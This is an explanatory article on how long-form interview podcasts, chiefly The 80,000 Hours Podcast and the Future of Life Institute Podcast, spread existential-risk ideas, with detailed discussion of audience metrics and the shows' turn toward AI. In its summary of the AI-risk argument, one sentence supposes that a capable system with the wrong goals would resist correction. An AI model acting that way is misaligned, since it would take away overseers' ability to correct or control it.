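# Long-form interview podcasts as a channel for existential-risk ideas

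## What existential risk is and how podcast audiences are counted

Since the mid-2010s, researchers who study threats to humanity's survival have explained their arguments in podcast interviews lasting one to four hours. Some shows belong to organisations that want to reduce those threats, and others to independent hosts who have much larger audiences and usually discuss other subjects. To judge what the interviews achieved, a reader needs to know what the guests were arguing for and how the podcast industry counts listeners.

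### The ideas

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. This includes futures in which people survive but can never regain that potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity recovers.

A nuclear war would be a global catastrophe if it killed hundreds of millions of people and the survivors rebuilt over a century or two. It would be an existential one if smoke from burning cities blocked so much sunlight that harvests failed and nobody lived, or if the survivors never rebuilt. An engineered pandemic is an outbreak of a germ that somebody has altered, for example to spread faster or kill more often. Most conceivable outbreaks of this kind would stop well short of killing everyone, and the existential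 risk comes from the few that might not. Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe without extinction if systems that people could no longer correct took over the decisions that shape the future and left humanity permanently without a say.

Philosophers still disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the candidate definitions and asks, among other things, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). The choice can matter when a disaster leaves a great future possible but very unlikely, because expected value then falls sharply while potential, on some readings, remains intact.

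Many researchers in this field have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the ways to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. Many also hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The usual case for longtermism has three premises: people who live later matter as much as people alive now, they could vastly outnumber everyone who has lived so far, and present actions can predictably affect how well their lives go. Someone who rejects all three can still want to prevent a pandemic because it would kill people alive today. Longtermism adds a reason to worry especially about a pandemic that would kill everyone.

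In the mid-2010s the field consisted of a handful of university institutes and charities that needed recruits, donors and a hearing from governments. Its arguments were hard to shorten. The case for worrying about AI, for example, begins with the claim that companies may build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The next claims are that nobody knows how to reliably give such a system the intended goals, that a system with the wrong goals would tend to resist correction because it would interfere with those goals, and that a capable enough system could succeed. The final claim is that research today can lower the danger. A listener who doubts any of these claims can reasonably reject the conclusion, so researchers had to defend them all, which is difficult in the space of a newspaper column.

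### How an interview podcast works

A podcaster uploads an audio file to a server and adds its address to an RSS (Really Simple Syndication) feed, a public list of episodes. Each listener's app checks the feed from time to time and fetches new episodes. According to the Reuters Institute's *The changing shape and new economics of news podcasting* (2026), this design let anyone start a show and potentially reach a worldwide audience through several apps at once, with no approval system and little use of algorithms. Listeners paid nothing. Large platforms have since gained some control over distribution. YouTube is now the most important platform for news podcasts in the United States, and its algorithms influence which shows people find.

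A podcast feed has no schedule, so an episode doesn't have to end after 30 or 60 minutes. The host picks the guests, asks the questions and decides when to stop, sometimes with help from a producer or two. Such shows are cheap to make. Scripted documentary series earned less than their backers had hoped, and the Reuters Institute notes that production has largely shifted to conversational shows, which are also easier to convert to video. These shows appeal to researchers with unfamiliar arguments because one interested host is enough to get them two hours in front of an audience. Many of the shows also have no editor to temper the host's enthusiasm.

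Most shows make their money from advertising. Some sell subscriptions or bonus episodes, though few people buy them. Pew Research Center's *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet* (2025) reports that 6% of US adults had given money to a news podcast in the previous year. A few shows depend on a parent charity. A show's funding affects what kind of audience it needs. Advertisers pay roughly by audience size, but a charity may be content with a few thousand listeners if some of them change career or donate. Audience counts can't show whether listeners do this, and researchers try to find out by surveying people who joined the movement.

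### What each count measures

The traditional measure is the download, one request for an episode's audio file. IAB Tech Lab's *Podcast Measurement Guidance & Compliance* explains that the working group behind the advertising industry's counting rules preferred "downloads" to "listens" because "listens" implies that somebody heard the episode, which the companies that do the counting usually cannot know. They work from the server's log of requests, and the app on the listener's phone seldom reports back.

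When Rob Wiblin, host of The 80,000 Hours Podcast, gave the show's figures for 2017 and 2018, he called download totals "massive overestimates" of how often somebody got, say, halfway through an episode. Some people stop after a few seconds, bots download files, and podcast apps automatically download many episodes that nobody ever plays. Wiblin still thought the totals were usable for comparing one year with another, assuming that the exaggeration stays about the same.

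The industry's rules deal with part of this. According to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab forces video podcasts under the same download counting rules* (2026), a valid download must include enough of the file to play for one minute, and counting companies must filter out known bots and data centres. The one-minute requirement refers to how much of the file the server sent. A phone can fetch that much in a moment, so a download may count even if the person stops listening after ten seconds or never opens the file. Companies must also discard repeat requests from the same device, generally within 24 hours, but the rules leave them some choice in how to apply this limit. Suppose one device requests an episode at 10:00 pm on Monday, 3:00 am on Tuesday, 10:15 pm on Tuesday and 11:15 pm on Wednesday. A company that resets its count at midnight records three downloads. A company that starts a fixed 24-hour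 window at each download it counts also records three, but not the same three. A company that restarts the window at every request records two.

Wiblin's assumption of a steady exaggeration stopped holding across the industry in late 2023, when Apple changed its podcast app. The app pauses automatic downloads of a show when someone has not played its latest five episodes for more than 15 days. Before the change, a listener who came back triggered a download of every episode they had missed. Apple's *Notice* (2023) announced that the app would now download only new episodes. WNYC Studios' *How Apple Shaped Podcasting* reported, citing the measurement company Podtrac, that downloads across the industry had fallen 15% by the following February. The public-radio programme This American Life lost 20%, and some shows at the US broadcaster NPR lost 30%. Presumably little of the decline came from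 people who stopped listening. Differences between a show's downloads before and after that autumn therefore partly reflect the change to Apple's app.

Downloads can also understate an audience, because people who watch on YouTube don't request the file from the feed. Webster reports in *Media Roundtable Discusses Measurement* that Pete Birsinger, who runs the measurement company Podscribe, estimated that only about half of podcast consumption now happens through downloads. That is one executive's estimate, but the shortfall must be large for a show watched mainly on video.

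Subscriber counts measure how many people follow a show. They leave out people who play a single episode because of its guest, which is probably a common way to first hear about an unfamiliar subject, and they include followers who lost interest long ago. Because the counts also fluctuate, Wiblin used the year's highest figure for the 80,000 Hours show, which he thought was a few per cent too high but the least sensitive to random variation.

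A view on YouTube used to require a click or some seconds of watching. Since August 24, 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame, including for podcasts (YouTube, 2026), so a video that autoplays while a cursor rests on its thumbnail now adds to the total. The company kept the stricter measure under the name "engaged view". Older videos keep their existing totals, and PPC Land's *Explaining YouTube views* (2026) notes that the public figures don't show where the old method ends and the new one begins. It adds that YouTube never published how many seconds the old method required, so outsiders can't convert one kind of view into the other.

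Spotify's *Introducing a New Standard for Podcast Plays and Upgraded Creator Analytics Experience*, from June 2026, defines a play as at least 30 seconds of listening or watching. Podnews reported in *Spotify redefines a "play"* that a user can add only one play per session. A play is better evidence of a human audience than a download, but it doesn't show that someone heard more than 30 seconds of a three-hour interview.

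Listening hours, the estimated total time people spent hearing or watching a show, are the most relevant measure for a long argument. A platform that controls its own player can measure them, but for downloads the total depends on a guess about how much of each file people played. Hours also don't measure attention, and podcast users interviewed for the Reuters Institute described listening while they commuted, walked the dog or exercised. The total is also the same whether ten people heard one hour each or one person heard ten.

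Download and view counts for the same interview can differ widely. Suppose a show releases a two-hour interview about engineered pandemics. The audio file gets 50,000 downloads, each by a different person, and the video gets 400,000 views.

| What happened | Number | Average time | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| File downloaded, never played | 20,000 | none | 0 |
| File played, soon abandoned | 10,000 | 3 minutes | 500 |
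| File played most of the way | 20,000 | 90 minutes | 30,000 |
| Video started by itself | 340,000 | 3 seconds | about 280 |
| Video watched by choice | 60,000 | 10 minutes | 10,000 |

The show's public counters record eight video views for every audio download, but the downloads produced about three times as many hours as the views did, so measured by time it is mainly an audio show. The total of roughly 40,800 hours is more than a million people would spend watching a two-minute clip to the end (about 33,300). However, only 20,000 people heard most of the argument, one for every twenty views.

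### How many people listen to podcasts

Podcasts now reach most of the population in the United States. For *U.S. Podcast and Online Audio Consumption Reach Record Highs* (2026), Edison Research surveyed 2,050 people aged 12 and over in January 2026 and found that 80% had ever listened to or watched a podcast, 58% had done so in the last month and 45% in the last week, all record highs. In August 2025, Pew Research Center found that 54% of adults had listened to a podcast in the past twelve months. Pew's yearly figure is lower than Edison's monthly one, although it covers a longer period. Pew asked only adults and only about listening, whereas Edison included teenagers and people who watch, which probably explains much of the gap. Podcasts narrowly overtook talk radio in 2025, with 40% of Americans' spoken-word listening time against 39%, according to an Edison study that Pew Research Center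 summarised in *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio*.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 US adults in August 2026, 32% said they get news from podcasts at least sometimes, up from 22% in 2020 but unchanged from 2025 (*News Platform Fact Sheet*, 2026). Only 5% preferred podcasts to other sources of news. Getting news from podcasts was more common among college graduates (39%) than among people with a high-school education or less (26%), and more common among adults under 50 (37%) than among those aged 65 and over (22%).

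Weekly listening is rarer still and varies by country. The Reuters Institute puts weekly use of news podcasts at 15% in the United States, 11% in Norway and 7% in the United Kingdom. Fewer than 2% of people across the countries it surveys call podcasts their main source of news. Listeners tend to be younger, better educated and more interested in news than other people online. A small research field looking for recruits might well want to reach this audience, though interviews about existential risk are only a small part of what it hears.

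The main shows that have carried those interviews, by the year in which each began, are:

- 2009: The Joe Rogan Experience, one of several large video podcasts that later took up AI risk
- 2013: Sam Harris's Making Sense, at first under the name Waking Up
- 2014: The Tim Ferriss Show
- 2016: The Ezra Klein Show, at the news site Vox and since 2021 at The New York Times
- By 2016: The Future of Life Institute Podcast, from a non-profit that works on existential risks
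- Mid-2017: The 80,000 Hours Podcast, from a charity that gives career advice

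## The 80,000 Hours Podcast

80,000 Hours is a British charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded it in Oxford in 2011 and named it after the number of hours in a typical working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). It gives free advice, mainly through a website, a job board and one-on-one calls. In June 2017 it started a podcast. Rob Wiblin hosted most episodes and Keiran Harris produced them, according to the entry *80,000 Hours Podcast* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

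80,000 Hours wanted the show to help listeners decide which problem to work on. It describes the guests as people from many career paths, including academics, activists, entrepreneurs and policymakers, who discuss the case for and against working on particular issues. A biology student who has read that pandemics are a pressing problem can hear someone with ten years' experience explain what the work involves. In a 2025 review of its programmes, the charity gave the more modest aim of keeping its users "engaged and thinking about important topics". This suggests that many listeners already know the charity and that the interviews hold their interest until they are ready to change jobs. By August 2026, more than 3,000 people had told the charity that its work had led them to change their career plans significantly, but that number covers all its services.

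Donors pay for the show, which carries no advertising. The charity's largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025 and also funds much of the research that guests discuss. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has appeared on the show five times, and Alexander Berger, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith were guests while they worked there. They know their subjects well, and there is no sign that the funder picks guests. The connection is still relevant to listeners when one of these guests argues that a field deserves more money.

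The charity was part of Effective Ventures, an umbrella organisation for several effective altruism projects, until it became independent in April 2025. In 2024 it spent about $10.4 million and had the equivalent of 37 full-time staff. The podcast accounted for 65% of the hours people spent with its content that year, and the website for 27%.

### Choosing guests and preparing interviews

For most of the show's history, the hosts did much of the editorial work themselves. According to 80,000 Hours' job advert *Open positions to grow our podcast team* (2025), Wiblin and his co-host Luisa Rodriguez recorded the episodes and also worked out which conversations could change important decisions, found guests, shaped each episode around its main arguments and tried to get it to the right people. Preparation involves reading the guest's work, drafting questions and looking for cruxes, the points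 that would change somebody's conclusion if they turned out differently.

Wiblin used to do some of this in public, asking on the Effective Altruism Forum before an interview what he should ask the guest. He posted at least 14 such requests in 2022, including one for the physicist Max Tegmark and one for Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control specialist whom he introduced as "sometimes EA critic". He wanted questions for Lewis about what effective altruists get right and wrong about nuclear weapons. The work took time. Wiblin asked for questions for the psychiatrist Randy Nesse in early November 2023, and the charity posted the episode in mid-February 2024.

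The team also runs a listener advisory group. Qureshi (2026) explains in *Introducing myself as a new host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast* that members receive a short survey after every release and answer it only for episodes they would have played anyway. The team uses the answers to decide whom to interview, what to cover and how to structure episodes. The survey is an easy way to compare episodes, but it can't show why people stopped listening, because those people are unlikely to be in the group.

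The guest list is broader than the charity's main interests would suggest. It includes AI researchers such as Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, heads of AI companies such as Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, and public officials such as Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister. The economists Emily Oster and Tyler Cowen have also appeared, as has the election forecaster Nate Silver, who criticized effective altruism on the show. Wiblin interviewed the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried in April 2022, seven months before his exchange, FTX, collapsed. But the most frequent guests belong to the effective altruism movement. MacAskill has appeared in six episodes, and Todd and Karnofsky in five each.

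After recording, editors cut and reorder the conversation. They suggest which passages to drop and which need clarifying, so the episode is tighter than the original conversation. The credits for one 80,000 Hours compilation list four audio engineers and two content editors, one of whom, Katy Moore, also handled coordination and transcripts.

Episodes are still long. Two new interviews that Wiblin and Rodriguez released on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* in February 2026, with Max Harms and Ajeya Cotra, lasted 2 hours 40 minutes and 2 hours 57 minutes. In *HugoB's quick takes*, HugoB called Wiblin a favourite host but barely got through a third of a typical three-hour episode before the next one appeared, and would have preferred episodes of an hour and a half.

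People can read transcripts instead of listening, but this isn't always quick. When the charity posted a transcript of Christiano's 2018 interview to the Forum, the site estimated the reading time at 185 minutes. The charity's more recent posts there mostly take 10 to 25 minutes to read. A commenter on *Changes to the 80k podcast*, a November 2025 announcement, wanted conversations of 30 to 60 minutes, perhaps divided by sub-topic, saying that few people can give two to four hours of full attention to an unfamiliar subject. Michelle Hutchinson, the podcast's director, replied that the team was interested in trying different lengths. The team had also begun putting more work into written summaries called "interview in a nutshell", which people can read instead of listening or use to decide whether to listen.

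### What the episodes are about

The show's own index had 277 episodes in July 2026. 80,000 Hours files most of them under several headings, so the counts below overlap.

| Subject | Episodes | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 90 | 32% |
| Existential risk | 71 | 26% |
| Engineered pandemics | 28 | 10% |
| Great power conflict | 26 | 9% |
| Global health | 25 | 9% |
| Nuclear war | 24 | 9% |
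| Factory farming | 18 | 6% |
| Climate change | 13 | 5% |

Over the podcast's first nine years, about one episode in three was about AI. Other threats to humanity's survival got much less time, but 28 long interviews on engineered pandemics is a large collection for a subject that most general shows rarely cover. The archive also has episodes on parenting, insects, housing policy and what fish can do, which have little to do with existential risk. These may have helped recruitment by giving people a reason to subscribe before they cared about the charity's main concerns.

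The July 2024 episode with the journalist Annie Jacobsen is about nuclear war. Her book *Nuclear War* follows one imagined attack almost minute by minute. North Korea fires a missile at Washington, and the US president has about six minutes to choose a response. The American missiles sent in reply have to fly over Russia, where commanders mistake them for an attack on their own country and launch as well. The war ends with smoke in the upper atmosphere, failed harvests and billions of deaths. The scenario has no probability attached, and it depends on several people making bad decisions in a row. It is useful because it shows how little time anyone would have to correct a mistake. It also connects a familiar fear to the less familiar question of whether humanity would recover.

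Andy Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, came on the show in 2021. In the 1990s he had helped to dismantle a former Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that could produce anthrax by the tonne. He argued that governments could make biological weapons obsolete. An attacker would gain little from releasing a new germ if routine genetic sequencing detected it within days and manufacturers could produce a matching vaccine or treatment within weeks. The proposal is specific enough to give a listener with a biology or engineering degree an idea of what jobs might exist.

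More recently these subjects have tended to come up through AI. In January 2026 Wiblin recorded an interview about biological weapons with the researcher Richard Moulange, mostly about what AI changes. On a test of practical laboratory problem-solving in virology, AI models had scored 45% and expert virologists 22%. According to the 80,000 Hours episode notes, Moulange explained why the most dangerous help goes to people with moderate skills rather than amateurs, then described three kinds of defence. Such an episode can count towards both pandemics and AI in the index.

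### The audience from 2020 to 2024

The first three columns of figures below come from the charity's 2025 review. The last two follow from them by division.

| Year | Interviews | Listening hours | Subscribers | Hours per subscriber | Average number listening at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 128,881 | 32,369 | 4.0 | 15 |
| 2021 | 29 | 195,902 | 41,190 | 4.8 | 22 |
| 2022 | 33 | 275,194 | 60,738 | 4.5 | 31 |
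| 2023 | 31 | 306,205 | 78,445 | 3.9 | 35 |
| 2024 | 45 | 374,880 | 99,416 | 3.8 | 43 |

Listening hours include everything people heard or watched on any of the show's feeds. Subscribers are followers of the original feed on Apple Podcasts, Spotify and YouTube. The average number of people listening at any given time is the year's listening hours divided by the number of hours in a year. The charity puts this average at about 43 for 2024.

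Listening hours and subscribers both roughly tripled in four years. Hours per subscriber peaked in 2021 and then fell by about a fifth. In 2024, the average subscriber listened for 3.8 hours, the equivalent of one and a half interviews out of 45. The subscriber count includes lapsed followers, so active subscribers probably listened to more, though some of the hours came from people who never subscribed. The figures are also best guesses, and the charity warns that some differ from those in its earlier reviews because its tracking methods have changed.

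The team released 14 more interviews in 2024 than in 2023, an increase of 45%, but listening hours rose by only 22%. YouTube supplied 20% of the 2024 hours. The audio apps supplied the other 300,000 or so, slightly fewer than the whole show had in 2023. 80,000 Hours also describes listening on platforms such as Spotify and Apple as mostly flat and credits video with the growth. Regular subscribers apparently did not listen much more when there were more episodes, perhaps because they were already short of time, like HugoB. The show's growth therefore depended on finding new people.

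### The move to video

In late 2024 the podcast team adopted a "video-first" strategy and began filming its interviews. Monthly engagement in March 2025 beat the show's previous record by 43%, and June beat the record again, by 59%. In June the charity projected 560,000 hours of listening and watching for 2025, 50% more than in 2024 and equivalent to an average audience of 64 people at any moment. YouTube accounted for 64% of engagement time in June.

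By a rough estimate, the audio audience probably stayed about the same size while a larger one, measured in hours, formed on YouTube. The podcast averaged 31,240 hours a month in 2024, so the record month before March 2025 must have had at least that many. If June's 59% is an increase on March, June had at least 71,000 hours. The 36% from outside YouTube would then be at least 25,600 hours, compared with about 25,000 a month from outside YouTube in 2024.

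In its review, the charity wrote that growth on YouTube may be less exciting than growth elsewhere because viewers there may be less engaged. Someone who has followed a show for three years and listens to a whole interview is probably more likely to apply for a job in biosecurity than someone who watches ten minutes of the same interview after an algorithm recommends it. No published figure compares how many people in each group later apply for such jobs.

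In July 2025 the charity launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel with a separate team. Its videos were much shorter than the interviews and soon overtook them in audience. The channel's first long video, a 34-minute film about the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, had 5.1 million views by the time of the review. If each view lasted about four and a half minutes on average, that film alone matched the podcast's total audience hours for 2024. The new channel had more than 150,000 subscribers, over three times as many as the charity's main YouTube channel. 80,000 Hours expanded both formats, although reach alone would have been a good reason to move money from interviews to films.

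### The decision to concentrate on AI

In early 2025 the charity decided to focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had long ranked AI first among the world's problems, and its staff had come to think that AGI might arrive within a few years. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach*, the announcement, acknowledges that the focus has downsides and that some readers would disagree with it because they expect AGI later, think it less dangerous, or believe the charity did more good when it covered many problems.

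For the podcast, this meant a larger team and a narrower subject. In *80,000 Hours is hiring a podcast host and chief of staff*, the charity said it wanted to turn the podcast team into "a more comprehensive media platform" for AGI. It considered releasing three episodes a week, reacting faster to news and inviting more famous guests. Hutchinson, who had led the charity's career advisers, took over as director so that Wiblin could spend more time on interviews.

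In *Changes to the 80k podcast*, Hutchinson (2025) told listeners in November that around 80% of episodes would be about AI for the foreseeable future. She gave two reasons for expanding the show. First, in a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey, 45% of respondents who credited 80,000 Hours with a significant influence on them named the podcast as an important part of it. Second, more and more people in government and business had to make decisions about AI without a technical background, and the team had studied the subject for a decade.

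The first reason relies on a 2023 survey of people who had heard a podcast on which AI was one subject among many. Their answers support spending more on that podcast, but they don't show that a podcast mostly about AI would have the same influence.

The podcast shifted quickly towards AI, judging by the episode titles 80,000 Hours posted to the Forum, though the list omits a few episodes and sorting by title is rough. Of the 34 posts for episodes 178 to 211, from February to the end of 2024, eight were mainly about AI, or ten counting an episode about household robots and one partly about AI's effect on farm animals. Of the 29 posts that followed in 2025, excluding the end-of-year highlights, 24 (83%) were about AI. Five of those 24 were short-notice discussions of OpenAI's attempts to change its non-profit structure, or follow-ups to them. The exceptions included Ian Dunt on why British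 governments get so little done, Hugh White on US foreign policy and Andrew Snyder-Beattie on defence against pandemics. So the team had already been devoting about 80% of episodes to AI for most of a year when Hutchinson announced the 80% figure.

The intended audience also changed. Hutchinson wrote that students had become less of a priority because they take longer to reach a job in which they can act on what they hear. The team now had in mind people who already held relevant positions. This follows from the belief that AGI may come soon. If the important decisions are made within the next few years, an official who writes AI policy will be able to influence them, but a second-year undergraduate will mostly be too late. The drawback is that if AGI takes 20 years, the charity will have neglected students who will by then be among the people in charge.

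### What listeners objected to

The announcement drew unusually frank replies on the Forum. Matt Lerner wrote that he listened much less than before the change and rarely shared episodes with people outside effective altruism. He said most of his acquaintances were tired of hearing about AI, but he thought many of them would have enjoyed a three-hour episode on vaccines, subscribed, and learned about AI later. His comment received 108 points, compared with 79 for the announcement. Another commenter said they had recommended the podcast to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since it switched to AI. A third, who worked in AI and was interested in safety, also preferred the older show.

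Several people found the AI episodes repetitive. Ozzie Gooen complained that non-technical discussions of AI return to the same questions and make little progress, and urged the team to look for neglected subtopics. A listener who signed as HillaryfromCanada said she missed episodes like Rachel Glennerster's on how governments can encourage firms to develop vaccines, which had permanently changed how she thought. She also objected that nearly all the people discussing AI risk on the show came from a narrow group, mostly white, Western, middle-class and technical. She argued that such a group could not know the main risks for everyone else.

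Yarrow Bouchard wanted guests who doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. Most of the show's AI guests expect large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to keep improving as companies add data and computing power, perhaps until they match people at most work. Bouchard suggested François Chollet, Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and Jeff Hawkins, well-known researchers who think AGI needs different ideas, along with Edan Meyer, a less famous one. Bouchard argued that even a host who is 95% sure the sceptics are wrong would gain from interviewing them, because people who talk only to those who agree with them forget which of their assumptions need defending. This matters particularly for a show that hopes to persuade, because an official who has read LeCun and hears no answer to him on the podcast may reasonably conclude that the host doesn't have one.

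Hutchinson thanked the critics and agreed that the team had to find subjects that were really different. She promised that episodes like Glennerster's would continue, but less often. She responded to the worry that too many episodes would drive subscribers away by saying that most recent growth had come from YouTube, where people rarely find new episodes through a subscription. She added that this was tentative, and that the team might focus on quality instead of quantity if the YouTube audience turned out to be much worse than others.

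Wiblin went further in his answer, accepting that "we've swung too far away from what people like about the show". He had independently begun to worry that the show had become too narrow and repetitive during 2025. He planned a wider range of topics and more unexpected guests, but warned Forum readers not to expect the old show back because the team was now "working with a different theory of change".

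Lerner's main complaint was that the podcast had become a niche product for people who already think AI is very important, and was "preaching to various existing choirs". He thought it would do the most good among powerful people who had not yet made up their minds, but that they would never start listening. Wiblin replied that a show can be useful without converting anyone. He mentioned the AI Policy Podcast, which he considered much less interesting than the old 80,000 Hours show but very influential. If other events persuade officials that AI matters, those officials will need detailed material, which a podcast can supply. An interview that repeats familiar points may bore subscribers but still persuade new viewers who find it through YouTube recommendations.

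Lerner and Wiblin were partly describing different audiences. The people who commented were mostly long-standing fans who use audio apps and read the Forum, and the team no longer made the show mainly for them. Their complaints are good evidence of what that group thinks, but a civil servant who finds an episode on YouTube may react differently. Still, Lerner had identified a real problem, because a fan who recommends the show to a friend reaches somebody outside the movement who already trusts them. Wiblin's case depends on YouTube's recommendations making up for any loss of fans' recommendations, and the rise in viewing hours cannot show that they do.

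### Changes in 2026

The expansion went ahead. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), published in March, reports that the podcast team had seven staff and new hires, including two hosts, would bring it to ten. Zershaaneh Qureshi, previously a researcher and writer at the charity, introduced herself as a host in June, and by August 80,000 Hours also listed Tom Reed as a host alongside Wiblin and Rodriguez. By then the podcast team had become the Studio team, with a studio in London, and a producer's job was advertised at £93,000 to £113,000 a year. If ten people cost about £100,000 each to employ, the payroll is around £1 million a year, or a little under £2 per hour of listening at the mid-2025 rate, excluding equipment, office costs and contractors.

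The show also changed how it described itself. In February it still advertised in-depth conversations about the world's most pressing problems, but by the summer it advertised "The most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else." *Producer*, the August job advert from 80,000 Hours, names staff at leading AI companies and people who work in AI policy as key target audiences. It asks for someone whose instincts favour episodes that will have an effect over those that will merely perform well.

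The range of subjects widened only slightly. Of the 12 episodes that the charity posted to the Forum between the 2025 highlights and an interview with MacAskill in the spring of 2026, nine were about AI. The other three covered global health, a little-known biological threat, and the risk that a ceasefire in Ukraine leads to a wider war in Europe. Some of the AI episodes also covered other fields. In one, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence.

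None of the five sceptics Bouchard suggested was on the index's guest list in July. Some guests did disagree with the usual views on other points. Dean Ball argued in December 2025 that AI is a huge deal but that governments should not regulate it yet. The philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2025 had questioned how much AI companies gain from adding computing power, returned in August 2026 for an episode called "Where AGI timelines go wrong". Ord is one of the founders of effective altruism, so his dissent came from within the movement.

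The podcast's formats have changed more than its subjects. Wiblin now makes some episodes alone, including a 25-minute one in February on how forecasts of AGI had moved during 2025, and a follow-up in August about 2026. In another, he defended the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to lift its ban on using its models for mass domestic surveillance or for killing without a human making the decision. 80,000 Hours summarised his verdict on the critics' three main arguments as "mediocre arguments dressed up as hard truths". Solo episodes are shorter and easier to follow than interviews, but they have no guest to challenge the host's views.

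Public descriptions of the audience became more modest. In October 2025 the charity wrote that its episodes reached tens or hundreds of thousands of people and that listenership was around 60% higher than a year earlier. Subscribers numbered about 127,000 that November, 28% more than at the end of 2024. In August 2026 De Santis wrote in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that the interviews reached tens of thousands. This may only be a change in wording. The same post advertised a job handling projects that "currently fall between the cracks", such as evaluating the impact of episodes.

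## The Future of Life Institute Podcast

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre founded it with several colleagues in 2014, and it released its first podcast about 18 months before 80,000 Hours did. It also makes grants and campaigns for regulation, so many of the obvious guests for its show are its own staff, researchers it funds or its political allies.

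The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists $17.4 million in spending for 2024, including $8.4 million on grantmaking, $5.3 million on policy work and $2.1 million on education and outreach. Nearly all the money came from FLI's endowment, which received a large gift from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin in 2021, so the podcast doesn't have to attract advertisers. The report calls the podcast a "flagship podcast series" and groups it with op-eds and press commentary, but gives no separate budget for it.

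Aguirre told the podcaster Daniel Filan in an interview how the institute had changed. FLI began mainly as an academic group. It funded the first technical research grants in AI safety in 2015 and held conferences for researchers, companies and officials who were not yet talking to each other. It later concentrated on AI and took up more advocacy, especially after its open letter of early 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. Aguirre said FLI still wanted a pause on AGI, as well as mandatory licences for the most powerful systems. The podcast has changed in much the same direction.

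### Three hosts

In the oldest recording in the feed, from 22 December 2015, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute spends 12 minutes discussing whether the Paris climate agreement was a success. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released an interview about nuclear weapons three weeks later and then nothing until July 2016, when Ariel Conn started a monthly show. *FLI June 2018 Newsletter* (2018) confirms that start date. Her July episode, which FLI said was just for fun, was about whether an earthquake could wipe out humanity. Most of her early episodes lasted between 25 minutes and an hour. In September 2017 she interviewed Rob Wiblin and Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours.

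Her colleague Lucas Perry began a separate series on AI in April 2018. He took over the main show in the autumn of 2019, when Conn left the role, according to the institute's *FLI October 2019 Newsletter* (2019). Perry's interviews were longer, often over an hour and a half, and ranged as far as virtual reality and UFOs. After March 2022 the show stopped for seven months. The Future of Life Institute brought it back that October with weekly episodes, most of them 40 minutes to an hour long, and often split long conversations into two or three parts. Gus Docker, who studied philosophy and computer science in Copenhagen, probably took over then and is still the host and director. In 2026 the feed held 269 episodes with a median length of 65 minutes.

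### The limited series

Perry's AI Alignment Podcast ran for 29 episodes between 2018 and 2020. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Perry interviewed researchers in machine learning, governance, ethics, philosophy and psychology, so the difficulty varied a lot. An episode with Jade Leung on governance needed little background, but others were almost as demanding as a graduate seminar.

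In one of the harder episodes, recorded at a conference in Puerto Rico, Perry interviewed the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (Future of Life Institute, 2019). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the machine learns to maximise it, which goes badly if the programmer specified the wrong one. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches a person act and infers what reward the person is pursuing. The cooperative version treats them as players in a game who share the person's reward, though only the person knows at the start what it is. The machine therefore gains from learning what the person wants, and the person gains from teaching it, even if this means acting less efficiently for a while. Perry and Hadfield-Menell explained this and discussed what it might mean for AI safety in 52 minutes.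 The episode would suit somebody thinking of working in the field better than a casual listener.

*Not Cool*, the climate series, was for a much wider audience, and most of it required no scientific training. Conn interviewed more than 30 experts over 27 episodes, usually two a week, from September to November 2019. The Future of Life Institute's page for the series says that news about the climate kept getting worse while the solutions remained "vague and elusive", and promises answers to every question the team could think of. Guests explained how scientists link extreme weather to climate change, how heat affects health and why people distrust climate science. In the eighth episode, the mayor of Boulder, Colorado, discussed what a local government can do.

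Only a few FLI episodes that year treated climate change as an existential risk. In August 2019 Conn interviewed Simon Beard and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER's *Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat* (2019), they argued that it might make sense to study climate change as an existential risk, despite many unknowns, because it threatens the systems that civilisation depends on. Not Cool mostly dealt with harms that are serious whether or not humanity's survival is at stake.

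Imagine A World, an eight-part series from autumn 2023, was about what a good future in 2045 might look like. FLI had run a worldbuilding contest also set in 2045, and three members of the CSER team that came second discussed their entry on the podcast.

### How the subjects and guests changed

The table compares all episodes from 2017 and 2022 with a sample of 37 released between April 2025 and November 2026. The sorting relies on titles and episode notes, so it is rough. An episode with two main subjects counts under both.

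| | 2017 | 2022 | 2025–26 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 12 | 16 | 37 |
| AI | 7 (58%) | 7 (44%) | 37 (100%) |
| Nuclear weapons | 3 (25%) | 5 (31%) | 0 |
| Climate change | 1 (8%) | 0 | 0 |
| Biological risks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
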